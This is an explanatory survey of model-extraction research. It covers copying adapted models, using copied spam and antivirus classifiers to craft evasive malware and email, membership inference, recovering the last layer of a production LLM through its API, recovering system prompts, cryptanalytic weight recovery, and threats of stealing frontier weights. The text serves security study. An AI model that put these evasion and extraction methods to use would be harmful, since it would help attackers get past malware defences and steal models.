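A copy built on the same foundation model can pick up a skill that its training examples don't cover. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a language model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a fresh copy of the base on 11,000 of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose to 59.8%, or to 44.1% in a more standard training set-up. When they repeated the experiment with a different base, the accuracy stayed between 9% and 10%.

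This is an inefficient method of theft, since an attacker who wants letter counting can just ask for letter counts. But an owner can't assume that a customer's queries reveal only the skills the customer asks about. Some transfer can also occur without a shared base. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models passed on a preference for an animal to their copies through lists of numbers. With identical small bases, 97% of the copies showed more of the preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the bases differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

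### Adapted language models

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of adapted language models. It covers GPT-2, GPT2-XL and LLaMA, adapted to sort short texts into categories using LoRA, a soft prompt (ten learned vectors placed before the input), or four solved examples in the prompt. The attacker knew the base model and used only the top answer. With a thousand queries, the copy agreed with the original over 80% of the time on a task with 14 categories. Querying with texts written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as using real ones.

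To keep the three methods about equally accurate, Wen and colleagues used very little data to build the victim models: 300 labelled examples for LoRA on this task, 800 for the soft prompt and four for the prompt with examples. At the 6.6 cents per label used earlier for images, the LoRA victim's labels would have cost about $20. Copying the prompt with examples using a thousand queries would save an attacker from labelling only four examples. Real owners probably use more data, so the experiment shows that adapted models can be copied but not that copying them is worthwhile.

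When a public model is adapted only with a hidden prompt, that prompt is the only private part. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering such prompts from all 41 models tested, so a prompt alone seems to be a weak trade secret.

An attacker can also run the public base model alongside the victim and compare their outputs. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the differences to work out what type of adaptation the owner had chosen. With the victim's full output scores, they were right in 21 of 24 tests on victims built on RoBERTa, where guessing would get 6, though some tests reused the same victim. With labels alone they did no better than chance, and ordinary generated text also mostly hid the signal.

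Knowing the type of adapter was of little use to a thief. The attack that first identified the structure took 200 queries to reach 80% agreement in each of three runs, while plain distillation took 100. The comparison may be more useful to owners as evidence when they suspect someone of stealing an adapter file, because it could also tell whether two services ran exactly the same adapter. It scored a true match above a false one 94% of the time, although the final test covered only five adapters and again needed full scores.

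### Whether the attacker needs the victim

An attacker with the same base could fine-tune it on a few examples of their own instead of copying the victim. Extraction studies seldom report how well this works. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, an attacker who generates a picture of a named bird already has a label for it, but the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on those labels alone. Raj and colleagues' results suggest that this approach could work well. Four of their seven CIFAR-10 copies were more accurate than their victims, so much of the copies' accuracy came from the base the attackers had downloaded.

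*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did include the comparison. In its unusual setting, a company fine-tunes its private adapter on a client's confidential data, using a protocol that hides the data from the company but shows the client some intermediate results. The client is the attacker and tries to copy the adapter from those results. In the version below, the client saw the logits for 32 of its own examples and 512 public sentences, all from a single training step. The alternative to copying was to fine-tune the public base model on the client's 16 labelled examples per class.

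| Task | Victim's accuracy | Own model: accuracy / agreement | Copy: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 86.4% / 90.6% | 90.9% / 97.8% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 95.0% | 90.8% / 92.2% | 94.7% / 98.3% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 90.6% | 86.8% / 89.8% | 89.9% / 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 76.8% | 65.1% / 72.4% | 75.0% / 87.8% |

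With 32 to 64 labels and no theft, the client got within about 4 points of the victim on the first three tasks. Its model also agreed with the victim about 90% of the time, which many papers would count as a successful extraction. The victim's training included the same examples, which may have raised the agreement a little. Anyone who claims that an adapted model has leaked should therefore also report how often a model trained without it agrees with it.

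The copy was still clearly better than the client's own model, especially on the hardest task. On the Yelp reviews, it made about 40% fewer errors. But the client could also have bought more labels. The company had trained its adapter on 4,000 examples (1,905 for RTE), and 4,000 labels at 6.6 cents each cost $264.

Pre-training thus makes the theft both easier and less valuable. If a good base model cuts the number of expert labels a task needs from 50,000 to 4,000, then at $5 a label, a thief who already has the inputs saves at most $20,000 instead of $250,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, so for many tasks a suitable one may already be available and copying would save nothing. Copying an adapted model for its accuracy makes most sense when the fine-tuning data is private and hard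 to replace.

To predict this victim model's answers, an attacker still needs access to it. On RTE, the copy matched the victim's answer 87.8% of the time, compared with only 72.4% for the client's own model.

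## Copying a model to evade it or to learn about its training data

Some attackers copy a model to predict its answers rather than to use or sell the copy. Spam filters, malware detectors, fraud scores and content moderation systems are often small models, and each can block something an attacker wants, such as reaching an inbox or getting a payment approved. With a copy on their own computer, an attacker can test as many versions of a message or file as they like before sending one. The model's owner can't see or limit these tests. The copy also returns a score for every attempt, whereas the live system may return only a verdict or nothing.

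### Why a trick that fools the copy often fools the victim

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Adversarial examples are often transferable, meaning that an example designed to fool one model also fools another. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), this can happen even if the two models have different architectures and training data, as long as they do the same task.

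A linear filter shows why. Suppose that the victim blocks an input $x$ when its score $w\cdot x+\beta$ is above zero, and that the copy has weights $w'$. The most efficient way to lower the copy's score is to change $x$ in the direction opposite to $w'$. If the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ that way, the victim's score changes by

$$-\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w'$. The attacker makes progress whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, they have to change the input twice as much as someone who knew the victim's weights. A random direction is far worse. With 1,000 inputs, its $\cos\theta$ is typically only about 0.03 in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

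The copy's own constant, $\beta'$, doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker can still use a copy that inaccurately blocks far too many messages to learn which changes help. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in neural networks, where small changes to the input tended to move the outputs of the copy and its victim in similar directions.

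A copy used for evasion has to resemble the victim near the decision boundary, where the verdict switches from "block" to "allow". Most ordinary inputs are far from this boundary. If a filter receives 950 obvious messages and 50 borderline ones, a copy that matches it on the obvious ones and guesses on the rest will agree with it about 97.5% of the time, but will be useless for finding out which borderline messages get through.

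### How rough the copy can be

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images, and MetaMind returned a model that was 94.97% accurate without revealing its architecture. They then acted as outsiders who could see only the model's top answers. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, generated variations until they had 6,400 images, and trained a copy on MetaMind's answers.

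The copy was only 67.00% accurate at recognising digits. But when the researchers altered images to fool it, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of them, although people could still read the digits. A copy that started from 150 images from a public test set was 81.20% accurate, and 84.24% of the images altered to fool it fooled MetaMind's model. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that these attacks used 800 queries, which would cost 80 cents at a tenth of a cent each. As in many early studies, the researchers had trained the victim models in their own accounts, and recognising digits is an easy task.

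Papernot and colleagues' results on digits suggest that adversarial examples made with a more accurate copy transfer better to the victim. They trained copies with nine different architectures, and their results give a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and transfer, or 0.81 without the most accurate copy, which had the same architecture as the victim. They nevertheless conclude, from a further experiment on traffic signs, that there is "no strong correlation" between the two. In the digit experiment, even the least successful copy fooled the victim 43% of the time, so an attacker who can make several attempts may not need a better one.

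### The Proofpoint email filter

In the best-known case involving a commercial product, researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter and presented their work at a security conference in 2019. They called their code Proof Pudding, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the flaw, describes it as a way to build a "copy-cat" model from scores in email headers, the technical information attached to each message.

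MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers copied a model that Proofpoint used to score emails. They noticed that Proofpoint's product left the model's scores in the email headers, so they sent many emails through the system, collected the scores, and trained a small neural network to predict one of them from the words in a message. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. From the copy, the researchers learned which words raised or lowered the score, and they used this to write malicious emails that the real system scored more favourably.

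An outsider can't normally read the headers of mail delivered to someone else. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores could come back in bounce messages when a customer's own mail server rejected an email to a non-existent address. The company advised customers to have its product check addresses first, so that such emails would never reach their servers. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers. These measures left the model unchanged but hid the detailed scores that had made it easy to copy. An outsider who gets no bounce message usually doesn't even learn whether an email went to the spam folder.

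MITRE describes the result as a bypass of Proofpoint's protection, but Proofpoint rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer system that updated continuously for each recipient. The researchers showed that outsiders could learn to improve an email's score, but it is less clear how many more of their emails would have reached an inbox.

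Proofpoint also argued that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date. That depends on how much the rules change with each update, which the company did not say.

### Copies of antivirus products

Antivirus software is a harder target because it combines machine learning with signatures (patterns that identify known malware) and other checks. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, copied four leading products by sending each one at most 4,000 files and seeing only whether it classified each file as malicious. They used the copies to alter malware, then connected the real products to the internet and tested the altered malware on them. The table shows results for the type of copy that agreed most often with the products and the more effective of two methods of altering files.

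| Product | Product's accuracy | Copy's agreement with product | Original malware detected | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 58.2% |
| AV2 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| AV3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The high agreement figures are little evidence of how useful the copies are for evasion, because they mostly reflect that both the copy and the product can tell malware from harmless files. A perfect malware detector that had never queried any of these products would agree with each of them as often as that product is right, which is about as often as the copies did, or slightly more.

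Simpler copies, trained without the extra labelled data behind the best ones, agreed with the products only 79% to 83% of the time. Yet malware altered with their help evaded detection almost as well, and the products detected 58.4%, 99.0%, 83.5% and 99.7% of it. Evasion evidently depended far more on the product than on the quality of the copy. Rigaki and Garcia also conclude that high agreement doesn't guarantee successful evasion, although better copies did help more against the three public malware classifiers they attacked.

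Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Breaking the Black Box*. They studied 11 antivirus products and found that for 93% of the malware they examined, fewer than 20 bytes in a file determined the verdict. This boundary is unlike the smooth one in the linear example. If a product detects malware by matching one exact pattern, a change to the file either breaks the pattern or has no effect, and a copy that has learned what malware generally looks like doesn't help an attacker find the pattern.

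They therefore trained copies to predict both the verdict and which parts of a file decided it. On average, the copies located 85% of the decisive points. When the researchers altered the parts the copies had identified, 84% of the malware evaded the products, compared with 9% and 21% for two general-purpose methods that used only the copies' verdicts. The copies agreed with the products 97.4% of the time on average. This time the figure is informative, because the products themselves were right only 91.5% of the time. One product was right on 66% of files and its copy agreed with it on 98%, so the copy must have learned most of the product's mistakes.

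To get that level of detail, the researchers trained on roughly 100,000 pieces of malware and needed about 67 scans for each, or 6.7 million scans per product. Antivirus software runs on the attacker's own computer, and most of the products set no limit on scans. A fraud-scoring model on a bank's server would be far harder to study this way. The experiments tested only file scanning, so a product may still catch malware once it is running, or by checking it against the vendor's online services.

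Average agreement between these copies and the seven products fell only from 97.5% to 95.9% over seven months of updates. But Yang and colleagues used the same test files each time, so the result shows that the products rarely changed their verdicts on old files. Someone writing new malware would care more about how well a copy predicts verdicts on malware that appeared during those months, which the test didn't measure.

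*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that found that knowing which features of an input the victim examines is also important for evasion. MITRE describes a case in which the security company Kaspersky ran its detector on its own servers, but the program that extracted features from each file ran on the user's computer. Researchers studied that program, trained a substitute on the detector's verdicts, and evaded the real detector with most of their altered files.

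### Trying the real system, or a free model, instead

An attacker trying to evade a filter wants to get something past it, and copying the filter is only one way to do that. The earlier cost comparison is therefore too simple for evasion, since it suggests that someone who needs a particular filter's answers has no good alternative to copying it.

Attackers can experiment on the live system without copying it first. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) did this to Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial image recogniser trained on large amounts of Google's own data. Fooling such a model about one picture only requires learning how it responds to variations of that picture, which is much less work than copying the whole model.

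Suppose that a direct attack takes $k$ queries for each item and that making a copy takes $N$ queries once. Ignoring any final checks on the live system, the copy saves queries when the number of items $m$ satisfies

$$m>\frac{N}{k}$$

The more effective of Rigaki and Garcia's two methods takes 210 queries per file, and making their copies took 4,000, so a copy saves queries from the twentieth file onward. This comparison slightly overstates the copy's advantage, because altering malware directly against the products worked better than going through copies. But direct attacks were very slow, and the researchers stopped one after 24 hours. They are also easy to notice when a product is online, because the vendor may see hundreds of variants of the same malicious file, whereas an attacker can make a copy using files that are already in circulation.

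The value of a private copy therefore depends heavily on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. A spammer loses little, because anyone can open an account with a large email provider and send test messages to it. A fraudster who tests a bank's fraud score with real payments may lose a stolen card each time a payment is refused. This makes a private copy more attractive to the fraudster, but also harder to get, because the queries needed to train it carry the same risk. The fraudster would need another source of the model's outputs, such as an insider or a leak like Proofpoint's.

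An attacker who rehearses on an open model doesn't need to query the victim. Rigaki and Garcia altered malware using three public classifiers, and it evaded the antivirus products about as well as malware altered using the copies. One public model did slightly better than the copies against two of the products. The researchers still reject this option for real attackers, because a fixed public model falls behind as malware changes. That is plausible in the long run, but their experiment gives an attacker little reason to make a copy today. If a free open model works as well, a copy is worth no more for evasion than it was to the online shop that wanted an object recogniser.

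A copy is the best choice when the attacker has many items to get past the victim's model, failed attempts on the live system do the attacker serious harm, and the model has peculiarities that no public model shares. Yang and colleagues' results fit the last condition, since a public classifier can't reveal which bytes a particular product checks for. The same copy can serve both theft and sabotage. MITRE notes that the copied translation systems described earlier helped researchers find inputs that made the real services mistranslate words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

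### Learning who was in the training data

An attacker may also want to learn about the people whose records trained the model. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), lists attacks on training data separately from model extraction, but a copy of the model can help with them. *SoK*, the survey of attacks that exploit explanations, defines the two main attacks on training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, they reconstruct private information, either a whole record or a single hidden attribute such as a diagnosis.

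Membership inference is possible because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. As *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) explains, most methods use the model's loss on the example being tested. For a classifier, this is usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A low loss suggests that the example was in the training data.

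This simple test needs one query to the victim and no copy, but it is unreliable because some records are easy for any model to classify. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.97. If similar models that never saw the patient's record also give 0.97, the high probability isn't evidence that the record was in the training data. If they give 0.70, the record probably was in the training data.

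A copy can provide that comparison. The best earlier methods trained up to 256 models for it, which took about six days on a powerful graphics chip for CIFAR-10. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, trained far fewer models to imitate the victim's answers. With less than 5% of the computing power, they identified over nine times as many members as the best earlier method of the same kind on a dataset of clothing pictures, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Their attack requires the victim's probabilities and data similar to the victim's training data. The copies serve only as a point of reference, so the attacker still has to query the victim about the person.

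The very low false-alarm rate matters because most people are not in any given dataset. Suppose a clinic trained its model on 1,000 patients from a city of a million. A test that identifies half of the patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 500 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. A test that identifies only 5% of the patients but wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else produces 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so anyone it flags was probably a patient.

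An attacker might be able to learn about the victim's training data by examining only the copy. *Marich* (2023), a study of extraction using public data, ran membership inference on its copies. In most cases, the results were closer to the victim's than those from copies made by competing methods. Some similarity is likely even if the copy has learned nothing about individuals, because both models do well on easy records. A copy is probably more useful for model inversion, which can involve thousands of small adjustments to a guessed record. An attacker can test these on the copy without querying the victim again, though the copy can reveal only the information it retained from the victim.

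There is little direct evidence on copies of models trained on sensitive records. *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (2022) tested copies made from a victim model's explanations of how a person's data would have to differ for the model to change its decision. A lender might give this kind of explanation to a rejected applicant. Membership inference with these copies worked on models trained on shopping records and Texas hospital records. It mostly failed on the other models, perhaps because they were less overfitted, meaning less closely adjusted to their training examples. On the hospital data, the researchers also used a copy to infer patients' race, and minority groups were more exposed than the majority.

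A small medical or financial model can reveal more sensitive information about the people in its training data than a much larger general model. Learning that someone's record was used to train a model for an HIV clinic or a debt-collection agency reveals something they may want to hide, whereas being in a training set of web pages reveals little about a person. Specialised datasets also tend to be small, which makes overfitting more likely. Large language models have a different weakness, since they can repeat memorised text word for word. A low parameter count is not a risk in itself. A logistic regression with 1,001 parameters and a million training records depends very little on any one record, while a flexible network trained on a few thousand patients may depend heavily on each.

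This kind of attacker cannot use an open model instead, because open models were not trained on the clinic's records. The main alternative to copying is to query the victim model directly, which is enough for an attacker who wants to check a few people and can see the model's output probabilities. Copying is worthwhile mainly for checking many people with few false alarms, or for attempting inversion on a service that limits queries.

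## Why large models are valuable targets and what queries reveal of them

Most of the target models described so far took between a few thousand dollars and a year of several engineers' time to build. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and its owner reveals almost nothing about how it works. That makes it far more valuable to steal, but someone who can only send queries learns very little about its internal workings.

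### What a frontier model costs

Estimates of training costs usually refer to the final run, which produces the released model. According to data from the research organisation Epoch AI, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

Developing a model costs much more than that. Before the final run, a company pays for experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two amounts for three companies:

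| Company and period | All R&D computing | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they went public. The costs of the final runs are rough estimates.

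Staff costs are smaller, at least at the two companies that have published them. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million of its $314 million in expenses on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million of its $312 million in the first half of that year. Epoch AI can't separate staff from other costs for Anthropic, and its estimates for the company are somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports. It estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on R&D computing, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. If final runs took the same share of R&D computing as at the other three companies, they cost Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion. The estimates don't list data separately. R&D computing includes generating synthetic data, and the $2.9 billion presumably includes whatever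 Anthropic paid for other people's data.

These amounts are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

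A thief who takes the weights benefits from the company's failed experiments as well as its final training run, because the finished model reflects what the company learned from them. The thief doesn't learn how to build the next model, though. As with small models, the value of the theft also depends on the alternatives. Nobody sells a frontier model's weights, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that these trail the frontier by a roughly constant lag. Stolen weights are therefore worth about as much as a lead of that length, and they lose most of their value once open models catch up.

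That lead is worth most to a competitor who can't afford to train a frontier model. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### What providers keep secret

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. It gave two reasons, competition and safety. Google also withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model. Providers of frontier models typically keep these things private:

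- The weights.
- The architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the total number of parameters.
- The training data and the training recipe.
- The full probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries or more. Customers see at most a few of these numbers.
- The reasoning traces, which many providers hide or summarise.

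Since most R&D computing goes into finding out what works, the recipe may be worth more to a rival than any detail of the architecture. It is also hard to keep secret, and sometimes a rival can reproduce a result just from knowing that it is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that researchers talk and change employers, and that several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

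### How a model's answers give away its last layer

Queries can reveal part of a model's architecture and even some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used linear algebra to show this on OpenAI's models.

For a prompt $p$, the model first computes a hidden state $g(p)$, a list of $h$ numbers. Its last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden state into logits:

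$$z(p)=W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is usually much larger than the hidden dimension $h$. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 8,192. Every logit vector is a linear combination of the $h$ columns of $W$, so the vectors have $l$ entries but all lie in a subspace with only $h$ dimensions.

Consider a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden states $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and the attacker collects the three logit vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$:

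$$Q=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sees only $Q$, but can tell that its third column is the second minus the first. Every further prompt would also add a linear combination of the first two columns, so the number of independent columns stays at two, which is the hidden width.

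The first two columns of $Q$ also reveal the last layer $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. These columns equal $WG$, where the columns of $G$ are the first two hidden states. In both $W$ and $WG$, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second, so the attacker knows how the tokens relate to one another. But the attacker can't determine $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give the same answers.

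In real models, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop to almost nothing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On LLaMA 65B, it came within 2 of the true width. The method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

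No commercial service returned full logit vectors, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, and let customers add a bias $B$ to the logit of any token they chose. A large bias brings a token into the top five. If $y_i$ is then its log-probability and $y_R$ that of a reference token, the difference between their original logits is

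$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

Each query gave four such differences, and enough queries covered the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
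| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, and it matched the real weights almost perfectly after they corrected for $G$.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has $32{,}000\times 8{,}192\approx 262$ million parameters, or 0.4% of the total, and the attacker cannot determine the 67 million numbers in $G$. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences, and that they saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond it. They aimed to show that extracting exact parameters from a large commercial model was possible. The model's width is mildly informative, since wider models tend to have more parameters.

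### Estimating size after the APIs changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. By 2026, most commercial providers had withdrawn the bias setting and returned only the log-probability of the token the model chose, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This stops the 2024 attack and also hides information about the model's internal state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the full next-token probabilities determine the model's final hidden state at each token, up to a linear transformation.

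Ellis and colleagues found that an attacker can still estimate the width, but at a much higher cost. They sampled each of thousands of odd prompts so many times that the same large set of tokens turned up for most of them, then applied the subspace argument to those tokens. To estimate depth, they timed the model's responses to long prompts, because response time grows with the number of layers. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50%, even when they supplied the correct width.

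Roughly estimating a typical target's dimensions took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack would have needed. Those tokens would cost $150,000 at $0.375 per million, Google's promotional price for a small model. The researchers didn't test the method on a commercial service, where varying traffic and unknown hardware would make the timing harder to interpret.

Trivia questions can reveal a model's approximate size. Li (2026) observes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a minor museum. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, tested 93 open-weight models of known size on them, and found that the share of correct answers rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. A closed model's score therefore estimates its size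 to within a factor of about three. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

None of these methods gives a rival a usable part of the model. Knowing that a competitor's model has about a trillion parameters helps a company estimate what the model costs to run, but doesn't help it build one like it.

### Exact recovery of very small networks

Queries can reveal every parameter of a sufficiently small network, apart from ambiguities that don't affect its answers. The methods come from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Most depend on a common unit, the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and at each crease one unit switches on or off.

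Take a network with one input and one unit:

$$f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x-4)$$

Suppose a network with one ReLU unit outputs zero until $x=2$, after which its output rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds this bend knows that the unit's bias is −2 times its incoming weight, and that its incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 6, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. With many inputs, the change in slope across the bend is proportional to the unit's incoming weights. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can work out what it sends to the second and repeat the process.

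Jagielski and colleagues could do this for a single hidden layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) applied a faster method to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. However, *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that flaws in the general approach had prevented anyone from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer. It corrected these flaws and extracted deeper networks from start to finish, although rounding errors still limit how deep the method can go.

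The attacks of 2026 require less knowledge of the target model, but the networks they recover are still tiny. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered small image networks without knowing their architecture in advance. Recovering one of them took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. Their larger test models were variants of LeNet-5, a 1990s design for reading handwritten digits.

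Models that classify colour photographs are already much harder to reconstruct. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, tried to reconstruct two CIFAR-10 classifiers from hard labels. They gave their attack information that no outsider would have, including the victims' internal activations and some of their true weights, but the reconstructed models agreed with the victims on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

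Carlini and colleagues listed why such extraction attacks fail on commercial language models. The attacker has to send whole tokens, so they can't change an input slightly to find where the network's slope changes abruptly. The models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and they contain components the attacks can't handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have extracted, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

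Hasan and Vassilev (2026) have since made progress on smooth activation functions in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, using curvature instead of creases. Each hidden unit bends the output in the direction of its own weights, so the measured curvature combines a contribution from each unit. Using 8,193 queries to one block of a small vision transformer, they recovered the directions of the weights with an average alignment of 0.92 or more, where 1 is perfect. When they rebuilt the block from these directions and put it back, the classifier gave the same answer on over 92% of images.

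But the attacker has to feed chosen numbers directly into a block in the middle of the model and read its exact output, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) likewise attacks a block in isolation. The number of queries also grows quickly with the size of the block. One set of curvature measurements on a block with $d$ inputs takes $2d^2+1$ queries, which is 8,193 for Hasan and Vassilev's 64-input block and about 134 million for a block with 8,192 inputs, as in LLaMA 65B.

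Nobody can copy a frontier model's weights through its API, mainly because nobody knows how to compute them from the answers. The amount of information in the weights is a smaller obstacle. The largest open-weight model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters, over a million times as many as the eight-layer network of 2023. At 4 bits each, they contain 6.4 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits, so 385 billion tokens could in principle carry enough information to determine the weights. At $20 per million tokens, the price of Google's flagship model, they would cost $7.7 million. Real text is predictable and carries far less information per token, so the true minimum is higher.

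### Taking the file

Someone who wants an exact copy of a frontier model therefore has to steal its weights. (An attacker who would settle for a model with similar abilities can train one on the victim's answers instead.) RAND's five levels of attacker give an idea of who could attempt a theft:

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
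| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A capable state's ordinary operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND defines five security levels that correspond to levels of attacker, and a company at a given level can probably stop attackers up to that level. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs, but not an ordinary operation by a capable state. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment.

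Stealing a large model costs much less than developing one. A $10 million operation costs a small fraction of what a final training run does, and even $1 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing in 2025. For a state that has the necessary people, the decision depends mainly on the chance of success and the consequences of getting caught. Such an operation would not be worthwhile for a classifier of product photographs, and for many small models it would be unnecessary because the file is already on the user's phone.

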